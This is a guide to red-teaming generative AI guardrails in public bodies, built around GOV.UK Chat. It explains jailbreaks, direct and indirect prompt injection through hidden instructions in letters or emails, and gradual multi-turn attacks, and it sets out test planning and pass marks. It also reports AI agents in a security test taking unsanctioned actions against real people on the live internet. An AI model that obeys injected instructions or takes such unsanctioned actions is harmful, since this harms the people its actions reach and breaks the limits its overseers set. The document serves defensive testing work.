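# Red teaming the guardrails of deployed generative AI in the public sector: how to test, how often to repeat it, and how to use the findings

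## What guardrails, data protections and red teaming are

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and adapt their attempts to make a system fail. Public bodies use it on their generative AI chatbots and assistants, which run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies. They want to find out whether the controls around the model stop people who try to get past them.

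Some of those controls are guardrails, which block, change or redirect a system's inputs or outputs while the system runs, for example by refusing a request for help with fraud. Others are data protection controls, which limit what personal or confidential data the system can take in, retrieve, reveal or store. Both are part of the deployed system, which includes the model and the instructions, document search, filters, permissions and interface that the agency has put around it.

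GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant, is a convenient case study because its builders have published so much about how it works. The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened it to users of the GOV.UK phone app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Chat answers from published government guidance. It makes no decisions and cannot access anyone's tax or benefit records.

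### One question through GOV.UK Chat

GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "I have just had a baby, how can the government help me?" The fullest account of how the system handles such a question is *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025. It describes the pilot version, so details such as the exact model may have changed, but GDS's later technical writing describes much the same stages.

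**Personal data check.** The software compares the question with fixed patterns (regular expressions). Text with an @ sign in the middle and no spaces looks like an email address; sixteen digits in a row look like a payment card number. If any pattern matches, Chat rejects the question and tells the user. This data protection control is predictable and takes little computing power, but names and accounts of illness have no fixed pattern, so it can miss them. The new parent's question passes, and would probably still pass if it included the baby's full name. Published descriptions of the check differ. The terms of use, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), describe a filter that removes common forms of personal data, whereas DSIT describes rejection of the entire question. A tester has to establish which is true, since removal would let the rest of the message through.

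**Question routing.** GOV.UK Chat writes each question to a database and then passes it to an LLM, which picks one of the response strategies GDS has defined. The system returns greetings, asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and sends genuine questions about government guidance forward for an answer. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists protection against harmful or irrelevant requests as one purpose of this routing, so routing is also a guardrail.

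Chat also has an input guardrail that looks for jailbreaks, which are user inputs crafted to make the system produce what its rules forbid. The developer documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, describes a checker that sends the user's question to the LLM and gets back a pass or a fail. Before the first large pilot, GDS acknowledged in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that no LLM is immune to jailbreaking and that internal testing had already produced examples.

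GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, suggests thinking of a guardrail as a classifier that sorts content into acceptable and unacceptable. A classifier can err in either direction, and each error has its own measure. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their stated goal. The false block rate is the share of legitimate requests that a guardrail wrongly refuses. A guardrail that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless to people with legitimate requests.

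**Retrieval.** Chat now searches for guidance on the question. An embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search index returns the passages of GOV.UK text whose numbers are closest. The application sends those passages to the LLM with the question, so that the LLM bases its answer on them rather than on its training data. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

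The index holds about 100,000 of the more than 700,000 pages in the GOV.UK collection, split into roughly 700,000 passages. Much of the reduction in pages is a data protection control. GDS drops whole documents when their metadata, such as the document type, suggests that they contain personal data. It also drops content that does not suit a chatbot. Users cannot retrieve an excluded page from the index, whatever they ask. However, a page containing personal data could still get in if its metadata does not reveal this, and the model may have memorised public pages during training.

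**Generation.** The LLM writes a draft from the retrieved passages, the question and the system prompt. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the system prompt as the initial instructions that define the tone, style and limits of the model's replies. GDS's system prompt tells the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance and to write in GOV.UK style. Such instructions influence the model's replies but don't guarantee that it will comply. They are also hard to keep secret, so *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) advises developers to treat a prompt as configuration that an attacker may recover, and to keep passwords and private data out of it.

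According to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), Chat uses earlier messages as context for each new question. This helps a parent ask a follow-up question about childcare, but it also helps an attacker approach a forbidden subject gradually.

**Output check.** A further LLM call compares the draft with a numbered list of rules. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* gives personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what the rules exclude. The call returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the draft broke, and the user sees the answer only if it passes. This check also backs up the pattern matching at the start. DSIT considers it very likely that the check will catch any personal data that the pattern matching misses and that ends up in a draft.

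GOV.UK Chat keeps the question, the answer and the details of each LLM response for 12 months in an encrypted database. Only members of the GOV.UK AI team with the right permissions can see them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models behind Chat, cannot see them because the models run inside cloud accounts that GDS controls. The pilot's privacy notice, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, says that clearing the chat history does not immediately delete the copy on the server. After the public launch, Freelance Informer's *Self-employed* also reported a 12-month retention period.

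The order of these steps matters when testing for leaks because Chat stores the question before it attempts an answer. If the parent includes the baby's name and the patterns miss it, the output guardrail may keep the name off the screen, but the name stays in the database for a year.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap and are often treated as the same thing, but they lead a tester to look in different places. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define prompt injection as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled text as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types that text into the system, perhaps to make it disclose its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the system follows instructions hidden in a document, email or web page that it reads, so the user may be innocent. A filter for harmful content may not stop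 these instructions, because they can be as inoffensive as a request to forward a case file, which looks like ordinary office correspondence.

The weakness arises because LLMs receive the system prompt, the citizen's question and the retrieved pages all as text, with no built-in boundary between instructions to follow and data to process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends viewing the problem as one of an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into using its legitimate powers for the outsider's benefit. Developers train models to prioritise instructions over data and mark which text is data, but NCSC regards these measures as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not make. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted the agency's conclusion that such attacks will "remain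 a residual risk".

If the risk cannot be eliminated, its severity depends on what the system can read and do. GOV.UK Chat retrieves only GOV.UK pages and only writes answers, so an attacker would first have to get text on to a GOV.UK page, and could then only cause a bad answer. An assistant that summarises incoming mail for caseworkers is much more exposed, because any member of the public can send it text. If it can also open files or send replies, a hidden instruction could trigger those actions. Chat may also start to take actions. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team was experimenting with agentic AI, which would carry out tasks for users as well as answer their questions.

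### Where red teaming came from, and what it can discover

The term "red team" comes from American war games during the Cold War, in which a red team played the Soviet side to test plans against an opponent who was trying to beat them. In the 1970s the US Air Force had teams break into its own computer systems to see whether the protections worked, and "red team" later became the usual name for people who imitate a real attacker against an organisation. Developers of language models took up the term around 2022, when DeepMind used one model to generate attacks on another and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies. In 2023 more than 2,000 visitors to the DEF CON hacker convention attacked models from several companies. Villegas (2024), in *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds*, reported that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested five models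 and got past their guardrails with basic jailbreaks. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has since helped GDS to attack GOV.UK Chat.

Red teaming is one of several kinds of test an agency can run, and a made-up failure shows how they differ. Suppose Chat's output guardrail lets through advice on evading tax, but only when the user leads up to the request over six harmless-looking messages.

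A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a marking scheme, which IMDA likens to an exam. It is repeatable and gives good coverage of the failures its makers thought of, but it suits single questions better than long conversations and is poor at finding rare failures. If a system fails on one prompt in 10,000, a run of 10,000 independent prompts has only a 63% chance of triggering the failure at least once (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Raising that chance to 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. IMDA puts this second figure at roughly 10,000, which is too low, but the correct figure strengthens its argument that brute force is impractical.

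A red teamer has a better chance, because a person who sees a refusal at message three can change course at message four. The main advantage of such adaptive testing is that it can find failures nobody had listed. But the results depend heavily on who attacks, how skilled they are and how long they spend, and a red team's success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will run into the same failure. IMDA extends the term to cover harmless but confusing inputs. Those are worth testing, but they test reliability more than resistance to attack.

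A penetration test looks for weaknesses in the computer systems around the model, such as an administrator's page that opens without a password or a server that lacks security updates. It could reveal whether outsiders can read Chat's stored conversations, which a tester who only typed into the chat box would be unlikely to discover. It would not normally find the six-message route, because that route does not depend on a fault in the code. In practice, penetration testing and red teaming overlap. DSIT tested Chat for jailbreaks partly with AISI and partly within the IT Health Check, the UK government's usual form of security test. It reports the same result from both, that Chat was resilient overall but nobody could guarantee that every jailbreak would fail.

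Live monitoring might catch the tax advice eventually. It tracks real use, including tricks that no tester would have thought of, and Chat's two pilots recorded 508 jailbreak attempts. But monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened, and it may miss an attack that gets past both the guardrails and the detectors. GDS uses automated evaluation, expert review with red teaming, and live monitoring together, which seems right because they tend to miss different failures.

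### Why the developer's test does not settle the question

Companies that make language models red team them before release. Agencies benefit from this work because few public bodies could repeat, for example, a developer's tests of whether a model will help with biological weapons. However, an application built on a well-tested model can still be unsafe.

The agency and the developer count different things as failures. A general-purpose model may legitimately discuss party politics or suggest how someone should arrange their savings, so a developer has no reason to test for either behaviour. In GOV.UK Chat, however, political rhetoric is a breach, and GDS has designed the service not to give advice at all.

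The agency also adds data that the developer has never seen. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a RAG system can leak private information even when the base model is safe, because a user can retrieve documents they have no right to see. The remedy is to set the right permissions on the document store, since training a model not to recite its training data does not prevent this kind of leak. The tools an agency adds also create risk. Manipulating a chatbot without tools produces bad text, but manipulating an assistant that can write to a database may alter a record.

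Conversely, filters in a live service may stop a jailbreak that works on the model in the laboratory, or block the resulting output. The 2024 results on five bare models therefore do not show that every application built on them was unsafe. Only a test of the assembled system can show whether an application is unsafe, preferably through the same entrance that the public uses. *Support GOV.UK Chat* mentions a separate web interface on which departments test Chat, but citizens use the phone app, so a test through one does not examine the other's front end.

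Chat and its users then keep changing. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that Chat began on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude, and GDS has built it to take new models as they appear. The team added the output guardrail in July 2024 in response to red teaming, according to *Output guardrails* (2024). The search index changes whenever a department publishes or updates a page. The users were once recruited volunteers and are now anyone with the app. Changing how answers are displayed can also affect the guardrails. GDS is considering whether to show each answer while the model is still writing it, which tested well with users but would mean redesigning some guardrails, presumably because a check on the finished answer would come after users had seen the text.

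A test result therefore applies to one version of the system on one date. A round is one planned period of red teaming against a recorded version. A finding is a reproducible failure, recorded with the system version, the tester's steps and the effect. A regression suite is a set of past attacks and legitimate requests that the team reruns to check that old failures stay fixed and normal use still works. A re-test trigger is an event, such as a model change or an incident, that calls for testing before the next scheduled date. Some risk will remain after every round, and a named official, the risk owner, must decide whether to accept it, reduce it or switch the system off.

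## Planning a test round

A test result is only useful if someone can later establish what the testers attacked, so planning starts with recording the version under test. In its public record for GOV.UK Chat, DSIT gives the full identifier of the LLM, a Claude model, including its version date of 14 May 2025, and identifies the embedding model just as precisely.

An agency's private record also needs the text of the system prompt and guardrail rules, the filter settings, the data sources, and any tools with their permissions. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) adds network diagrams, limits on the number of requests, whether the supplier trains on users' data, and the results of red teaming by others. It also advises classifying each LLM separately where a system uses several. DSIT lists a single LLM for routing questions, writing answers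 and checking them, so a new model in Chat could change two guardrails (routing and checking) as well as the answers.

Data sources are harder to keep fixed. Chat's search index changes daily, so a tester who gets a bad answer on Monday may fail to reproduce it on Wednesday and not know whether a guardrail worked or a page changed. The easier remedy is to save the passages the system retrieved for each attempt. Copying the whole index for the length of the round is more thorough.

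### Attackers and what they can reach

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team, recommends starting from a possible real-world harm and working back to how someone could cause it, rather than starting from a list of known attacks. In one of its examples, a scammer sends an email containing hidden instructions to someone whose assistant summarises mail, and the assistant displays a malicious link. The planner writes down the actor (the scammer), the system, the technique, the weakness (the LLM confuses data with instructions) and the impact (possibly stolen data).

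The same method works for a public body. One example is an imaginary assistant that summarises claimants' letters for benefits caseworkers and can open claim files. Four kinds of attacker are relevant to this assistant or to a public chatbot such as GOV.UK Chat.

A curious citizen has access only to the public chat box. They have little time, copy jailbreaks from online forums and may want an embarrassing screenshot. The 508 jailbreak attempts in Chat's pilots suggest that such people are common, although GDS does not break the figure down by motive.

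A fraudster may use the same chat box with more patience and a clearer purpose, such as learning how an agency checks claims or getting someone else's details. A fraudster with stolen staff credentials would also have access to internal tools.

An insider already has legitimate access. A caseworker could ask the assistant about a neighbour's claim, and an administrator could read stored conversations or weaken a filter. In GOV.UK Chat, staff view conversations through an administration system that logs all access, but DSIT also mentions a separate analysis of question and answer data in Google BigQuery. A tester playing the insider should examine access to the data in both places.

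An attacker can use indirect prompt injection without logging in. Instructions planted in a claimant's letter can reach anything the assistant can access.

The plan should also cover users who mean no harm. The round should test GDS's 2024 claim that everyday users of Chat need not worry about seeing harmful content because only people trying to make it misbehave would produce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when it reaches someone who did not seek it, and their team has played users who were bereaved or considering self-harm. People in both situations will use a benefits service.

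How much the testers should know also depends on what attackers can reach. Black-box testers know nothing about the system's internals, like a stranger on the internet, while white-box testers have the design, as an insider might. An agency that rents a commercial model can usually test the model itself only as a black box, but it can show testers its own prompts and filters. This saves them days of guessing, and I would withhold the information only to learn how far an outsider could get.

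No team can test every combination of attacker and harm, so IMDA suggests ranking them by severity and likelihood. Severity rises when the subject is health or a person's life chances, when vulnerable people are affected, and when the application connects to other systems. Likelihood rises when output triggers actions without human review, or when there is too much output for anyone to review properly. By these criteria, the hostile letter ranks first for the caseworker assistant, which the curious citizen cannot access. For GOV.UK Chat, the order is roughly reversed.

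Within each scenario, testers should try simple attacks first. Microsoft's team found that handwritten prompts often worked as well as, and sometimes better than, methods that compute an optimal input from the model's internals. Real attackers seldom have the access those methods need. Testers can also skip attacks that rely on abilities the model lacks. For example, a small model that cannot read an unusual encoding will not follow instructions written in it.

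### Choosing the testers

For GOV.UK Chat, GDS combined red teaming by two central government teams, AISI and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, with reviews by subject experts from other departments. Other agencies can also hire a firm or recruit members of the public. The ratings of these options below are rough judgements.

| Testers | Cost | Independence | Subject knowledge | Coverage |
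|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own staff | Mainly staff time | Weak if they built the system | Strong on rules, forms and typical cases | Often narrow in attack methods, but easy to repeat |
| Central government team | Staff time, and perhaps a wait | Fairly strong | Limited on the agency's own work | Strong on attack methods |
| Outside firm | Usually the highest fees | Good, though the agency is the client | Varies by firm | Broad, especially with automated tools |
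| Members of the public | Recruitment, payment and supervision | Strong | Strong on what users need and how they write | Many backgrounds and languages, fewer skilled attacks |

The Japan AI Safety Institute says that whoever plans and conducts the attacks must be independent of the manager responsible for the system. That manager still has to explain the design and later fix what the testers find. Independence therefore matters most for the person leading the attacks, who can work with the agency's own experts without compromising the result.

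Those experts are hard to replace. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an LLM can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable at judging replies in specialised fields such as medicine. The same probably applies to benefit rules, where a wrong answer can look reasonable to a security consultant.

An outside firm with automated tools can try far more attacks than a few people working by hand. IMDA describes how Changi Airport Group had Prism Eval test its customer chatbot with software that writes an attack, scores the reply and refines the next attempt. The two organisations chose six categories to test, including hate, illegal activities and misinformation. Most of these would suit any chatbot, and IMDA notes that future tests would benefit from techniques more specific to the setting. A benefits agency hiring such a firm should therefore supply its own list of harms.

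The *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance) offers criteria for comparing red-teaming suppliers. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends contract terms on confidential information, security measures and audits, a ban on subcontracting, and a clause on who is liable if the exercise causes damage.

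Members of the public can find failures that specialists would not think to look for. In late 2024 IMDA ran an exercise with experts in language and culture from nine Asian countries, who found that biased output was not uncommon, both in everyday use and under attack. They were recruited because they knew what would offend or mislead people at home, which ordinary users also know. Language is a particular concern. Microsoft's team tested one family of models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals learned in English carried over surprisingly well. The team could not say whether this would hold for languages with less training text, so a Welsh public body should have someone attack its chatbot in Welsh.

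The choice of team shapes what an exercise finds, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) also concludes from a workshop on AI testing. The plan should therefore record who tests, with what skills and for how long. It should also let testers stop when the material distresses them, since a week of provoking a chatbot into discussing abuse or suicide can be hard on people.

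For most agencies I would choose an experienced attacker from outside the product team and two or three frontline staff. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the UK's communications regulator, says that even one person examining a handful of harms can do useful work. Recruiting testers from the public is worth the extra effort when a service has many kinds of user, but the agency will still need skilled attackers.

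### Authorisation and stopping

Testers need written permission before they start, because much of what they do would otherwise look like an attack. The permission should list the system, the dates, the accounts, the permitted techniques and the people to call.

The agency cannot give all of this permission itself. If it rents a model, the supplier's terms may limit the number of requests or forbid certain tests, and the supplier may hold logs that the testers need. Some suppliers give specialist teams more access. OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and disabled selected protections so that AISI could test the parts separately. A housing department is unlikely to get such access, but it can switch off its own filters on a copy of its system. CSET suggests comparing guarded and unguarded versions. If an attack fails against both, the result does not show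 that the filter stopped it.

Choosing between the live system and a copy is harder, because testing the live system can slow the service and set off alarms, but a copy may behave differently from the system the public uses. A sensible compromise is to do most of the testing on a copy that matches the version record, then confirm the serious findings on the live system with a few harmless attempts. The Japan AI Safety Institute says that testers may need to have some alerts suppressed. I would rather label the test accounts and leave the alerts on, because a real attack could happen during the test. Labels also make it easy to exclude test prompts from the usage figures.

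Testers should use data about fictional people wherever possible. For the caseworker assistant, the agency can plant fictional claim files and ask the testers to extract them. If a planted file appears in a reply, it proves the leak without exposing anyone. If real personal data appears anyway, the tester should stop that line of attack, keep only the evidence needed to prove the finding, and tell the agency's data protection officer. Tests involving some kinds of illegal material need separate legal advice before they begin. Ofcom warned in 2024 that UK law made it impossible for firms to test directly for child sexual abuse material without risking prosecution.

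The plan must also specify when to stop the test. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the parties to agree in advance on stop criteria, repair procedures, and a way to report urgent flaws before the final report. Sensible reasons to stop include real data leaving the system, any effect on a real claimant's case, and signs of a genuine attack. Someone with the authority to halt the test must be reachable throughout.

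Automated attackers need tighter limits than people, as AISI discovered in July 2026 while testing the hacking abilities of AI agents. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. The agents targeted real people and organisations, but these actions failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, and that AISI declared an incident and ended the tests.

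An automated attack on a chatbot is less dangerous, but it needs the same precaution. The rules should list the addresses that the attacking software may contact, and the network should block all others, so that safety does not depend on the software following instructions.

### Pass marks

Before the first attack, the agency has to decide which results would be acceptable. IMDA's Starter Kit splits this decision into how much to test and what score to require.

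An agency should test more when the stakes are higher. It can add breadth by covering more topics, more complicated inputs and more kinds of user intention. It can add depth by repeating each test, trying small variations, and looking at the worst score as well as the average. Repetition matters because an LLM may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. If money is short, IMDA suggests running the full set once and repeating only a targeted part, such as the prompts that produced borderline answers. IMDA also recommends a few simple tests even where a risk seems immaterial.

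The required score depends on the harm. For some harms, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", a limit that the system must meet whatever its overall score. A benchmark for terrorist content or self-harm should produce no failures. Passing shows only that the developer has dealt with the known prompts, and IMDA accepts that the system may still fail in unusual cases.

If there is no obvious absolute limit, the agency can compare the system with a baseline such as its previous version, the underlying model, a similar application or the staff who used to do the work. Matching the baseline means little if the baseline was poor, for example if the previous version leaked data. IMDA also allows an agency to base the pass mark on a quick sample test when it has no other reference point. The agency should then leave the sample out of the final score, because otherwise it would partly be comparing the system's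 results with themselves.

Litmus, GovTech's testing service, offers 1,600 prompts for testing Singapore's government chatbots. Its default pass mark is 95% safe responses, which agencies can adjust. At the default, a chatbot could give 80 unsafe responses in a full run and still pass. GovTech reasons that most users are harmless and no application can resist every ingenious attack. But even one failure on something like harmful specialist advice requires investigation, whatever the total score. This seems essential, because the score alone counts a rude reply the same as a dangerous one.

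For the caseworker assistant, the marks might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

- No attempt extracts a planted claim file that the user has no right to see.
- No hidden instruction in a letter causes the assistant to open, change or send anything.
- At most 5% of attempts to distort a summary succeed.
- The assistant wrongly refuses at most 2% of genuine letters, including letters that describe violence or self-harm.

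The last mark stops an assistant from passing by refusing almost everything. Such refusals would probably hurt the claimants in most distress first. As a similar safeguard when developing Chat, GDS set six criteria, including accuracy, answer rate and reputational safety. It aimed for each new version to improve at least one without worsening the others.

IMDA wants agencies to set these marks before testing so that they think explicitly about what they would accept and avoid "moving goalposts". A team that already knows its system scored 91% can easily justify a requirement of 90%. IMDA allows changes if they are properly justified. An agency might raise a mark after finding that a failure does more harm than expected, or lower it because staff now check every output. The simplest safeguard is to record the old mark, the new mark and the reason together, signed by the risk owner. Ofcom adds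 that firms should keep the option of ending a roll-out if the weaknesses are excessive. For a system already in use, this means agreeing in advance which result would lead the risk owner to switch it off.

### Laying out the round

Checking the plan against a published method helps to catch missing stages. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on 20 October, divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

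NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases when the draft came out for comment in July. In reconnaissance, testers learn what they can about the target, for instance by inferring the model family from how it refuses requests. In mapping, they identify every point where someone could influence the system. They attack it in the exploitation phase. In persistence testing, they check whether the damage lasts beyond one conversation, perhaps because the attacker has corrupted the assistant's memory. Testers then measure what the attack exposed, report it with reproducible scores, and turn successful attacks into regression tests.

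An agency does not need to give the phases equal time. A good version record shortens reconnaissance, and a chatbot with no lasting memory or tools needs little persistence testing. The caseworker assistant would need much more, especially if it kept notes between cases.

Remediation is the phase most likely to be cut when the schedule is tight. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and separate product teams have the resources to fix them. Bullwinkel and colleagues favour repeated cycles of attack and repair, since a repair can introduce new weaknesses. They aim to make attacks take more resources than they are worth. Their conclusions come from one company's account of testing its own products, without a controlled comparison of methods, but the need for repeated repair can already inform planning. Before booking the red team, the agency should reserve its developers' time for the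 weeks after the attack.

### People and institutions

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed industry cases and research and concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming began as a way of questioning a plan and its assumptions, but that AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model. They propose red teaming at seven stages of a system's life, from conception to retirement. At the start, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do.

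*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, reaches a similar view from 26 interviews and observation of three public events. It found that organisers usually gather a group, give it access to the system, ask it to provoke bad behaviour and analyse the results. This leaves out the organisation that built the system and the society that has to live with it. Public events also invite people to evaluate existing systems, which they have little chance to shape.

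Testing the whole deployed system addresses part of this criticism. Microsoft's team found that outdated media software in a video-processing application could give an attacker access to internal resources, a flaw they could not have found by conversing with the model. But testing the software will not show whether caseworkers have stopped reading letters because the summaries are usually right, or whether complaints about the assistant go to an unmonitored inbox.

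A test round can include half a day of discussion with caseworkers, complaints staff, a lawyer and someone from a claimants' organisation. They start from a successful attack in which a hidden instruction has made the assistant report that a claimant wants to withdraw. They then discuss who would notice before the payments stopped, whether the claimant could reach a person who had read the original letter, and who could switch the assistant off on a Saturday. Any gap they find gets an owner and a deadline, just like a technical finding.

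I doubt that a single round should go much further. A team with two weeks cannot examine seven stages of a system's life, and Majumdar and colleagues offer a framework and an argument for the wider exercise, but no trial showing that it finds more. Their question about whether the agency needs AI at all belongs in the approval process for the next system, before the agency signs a contract.

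## Testing the content guardrails

Testers begin at the chat interface with what IMDA calls output testing. They treat the application as a black box, send it prompts and judge only the replies. The system has failed if a forbidden answer reaches the screen, whatever its individual filters did, so this is the result to compare with the agency's pass marks. Output testing gives little help with repairs, so IMDA also recommends component testing, which examines the input filter, system prompt, model and output filter separately to find out which of them failed.

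### Finding the layer that failed

An invented example shows why an agency needs to test both the whole chatbot and its separate parts. Testers make 200 attempts to get advice on evading tax from a chatbot, and two succeed. The attack success rate is 1%, well below the 5% maximum for a pass. The testers then run the same attempts against the separate parts.

| Part under test | Attempts that get through |
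|---|---|
| Whole system | 2 of 200 |
| Input filter alone | 10 of 200 |
| Model with its system prompt, both filters off | 90 of 200 |
| Model without its system prompt, both filters off | 110 of 200 |
| Output filter alone, given the 90 bad replies | 45 of 90 |

The input filter provides almost all of the protection. If an attacker finds a wording that it misses, the model will comply about 45% of the time and the output filter will miss half of the resulting outputs, so more than one attempt in five will succeed. The system prompt helps only slightly. A team that knew only the 1% figure might see no risk in replacing the input filter with a cheaper one.

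The input filter, the model and the output filter each need a different test. Testers can replay the text of every attempt to the input filter and record a pass or a fail without involving the model. To test the model, they turn off both filters on a copy of the system. The output filter has to be tested on bad replies, and the whole-system run provides very few, because only ten attempts got past the input filter and the model complied with perhaps four of those. The testers should instead give it the 90 replies they collected with the filters off, along with reworded and translated versions.

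IMDA also describes disabling one component at a time and observing how the whole system changes. In the example, disabling the output filter would raise the number of successful attacks only from two to about four, which makes the filter look nearly useless, although it stops half of what it receives when tested alone. Both results are correct because the output filter has little effect while the input filter is working, but would matter a great deal if the input filter failed.

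Every component can pass its own test and the system can still fail. An input filter that reads one message at a time may let through all six messages of a gradual approach to tax evasion, while the model responds to the conversation as a whole. Only the whole-system test measures how many attacks get past all the layers. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates gives that figure only if their mistakes are unrelated, in which case three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%. GOV.UK Chat uses one LLM for routing, answering and checking, so a trick that works in one role may well work in another.

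A correct outcome can also hide a fault. IMDA gives the example of an application that answers correctly after retrieving irrelevant documents. Similarly, an attack may fail only because the search found no relevant pages and the chatbot apologised. A tester who looks only at the screen will wrongly credit the filters with blocking it. The team should therefore save each filter's result and the draft answer for every attempt.

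An agency also needs to know why an attack succeeded to tell whether it should add a rule or redesign its safeguards. CyberScoop reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak in Claude, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard architecture rather than patch that one weakness. It also concluded that giving government red teams deeper access could lead to more sophisticated findings.

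### Where the attacks come from

Testers can get their attacks from a fixed set of prompts, an automated attacker that learns from refusals, or skilled people. A fixed set published by someone else may have little relevance to the service being tested.

AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) gives a useful example from a testing pilot the foundation ran with IMDA. People send suspicious messages to CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service, and an LLM agent searches the web, scans links and judges whether each message is a scam. CheckMate isn't a public body, but a consumer protection agency could easily run a similar service.

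Advai, a British testing company, began with prompts from two collections of prompt injections, 300 from PINT and 100 from BIPIA, and added 50 internal prompts. Its experts then wrote 386 prompts to find ways this service could fail. Finally, LLMs generated 380 variations on human-written prompts, which Advai ran as 1,112 queries to estimate how often each kind of failure occurred.

The existing sets gave some initial insight but were not a strong indicator of overall robustness. The custom prompts added attacks specific to the service's job. For example, a scammer might alter a message so slightly that a person would not notice, yet CheckMate would call it legitimate. A general collection of prompt injections is unlikely to include that attack. The attack is also hard to construct, because the altered message must deceive both the agent and the intended victim. Advai found prompts of this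 kind the most difficult to produce and evaluate, and human evaluation took 115 of the roughly 137 hours it spent on the project.

The published account gives no failure rates, so readers cannot tell how many more weaknesses the handwritten prompts found. The foundation attributes CheckMate's resilience to its design, including separate checks on inputs and outputs and a limit of one message per exchange, rather than to the choice of LLM alone. This is plausible, but Advai tested only the inputs and outputs of the whole system, so it could not measure what each design choice contributed.

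IMDA likewise suggests adapting techniques from public prompt-injection benchmarks, since they may not work unchanged on a particular application. For a fixed set of prompts, it suggests at least 30 to 50 on a narrow topic and 100 to 200 on a broad one. An agency that writes its own set of that size can rerun it on every version and compare the results.

An automated attacker can do some of the adapting that a person would. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system with three roles. The challenger, an LLM, writes a test prompt. The target is the model or agent under test. The judge, also an LLM, decides whether the target failed and rates the failure's severity, likely reach and reproducibility, and its own confidence in the verdict.

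CART stores each verdict and uses it to choose later tests. It first tests every risk category once. After that, it mostly uses Thompson sampling, in which it draws a random number for each category and tests the category with the highest. After f failures in n tests, the number comes from the distribution Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), whose average is (f + 1)/(n + 2). A category with four failures in ten tests averages 42%, while one with no failures in 20 tests averages 5%. A category with no failures in a single test averages 33%, so CART still returns to areas it has barely examined. The challenger must also vary features such as the language, the format and the user's supposed role, because otherwise it could use the whole budget rewording one successful prompt.

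Zhang and colleagues compared adaptive testing, in which a challenger model writes the attacks, with replaying stored prompts unchanged. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, replay produced failures in 0% to 5.5% of tests, depending on the judge. Adaptive testing produced failures in 8.1% to 77%, depending on which of seven models served as challenger and judge. The choice of challenger accounted for about 74% of the variation, and the choice of judge for 6%. The failure rate averaged 58% with GPT-5.5 as challenger and 13% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agency buying automated tests should therefore ask which model writes the attacks and keep that model the same when comparing two versions of its chatbot.

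Like other red-team success rates, these percentages are a poor guide to how often failures occur in ordinary use. CART's are especially poor because it is designed to concentrate on areas where failures have already been found. Many of the failures also don't involve forbidden content. In the family of cases used for this comparison, most of CART's tests checked whether models express uncertainty properly or build on earlier falsehoods. Prompt injection had a low failure rate. An agency that wants to test its content guardrails should restrict the test categories to those that concern forbidden content.

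The fixed set is still useful alongside adaptive testing. On a different family of cases, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 showed less risk in following instructions under CART than under replay. The two methods tested different prompts, and an attacker that pursues one weakness spends less time on others.

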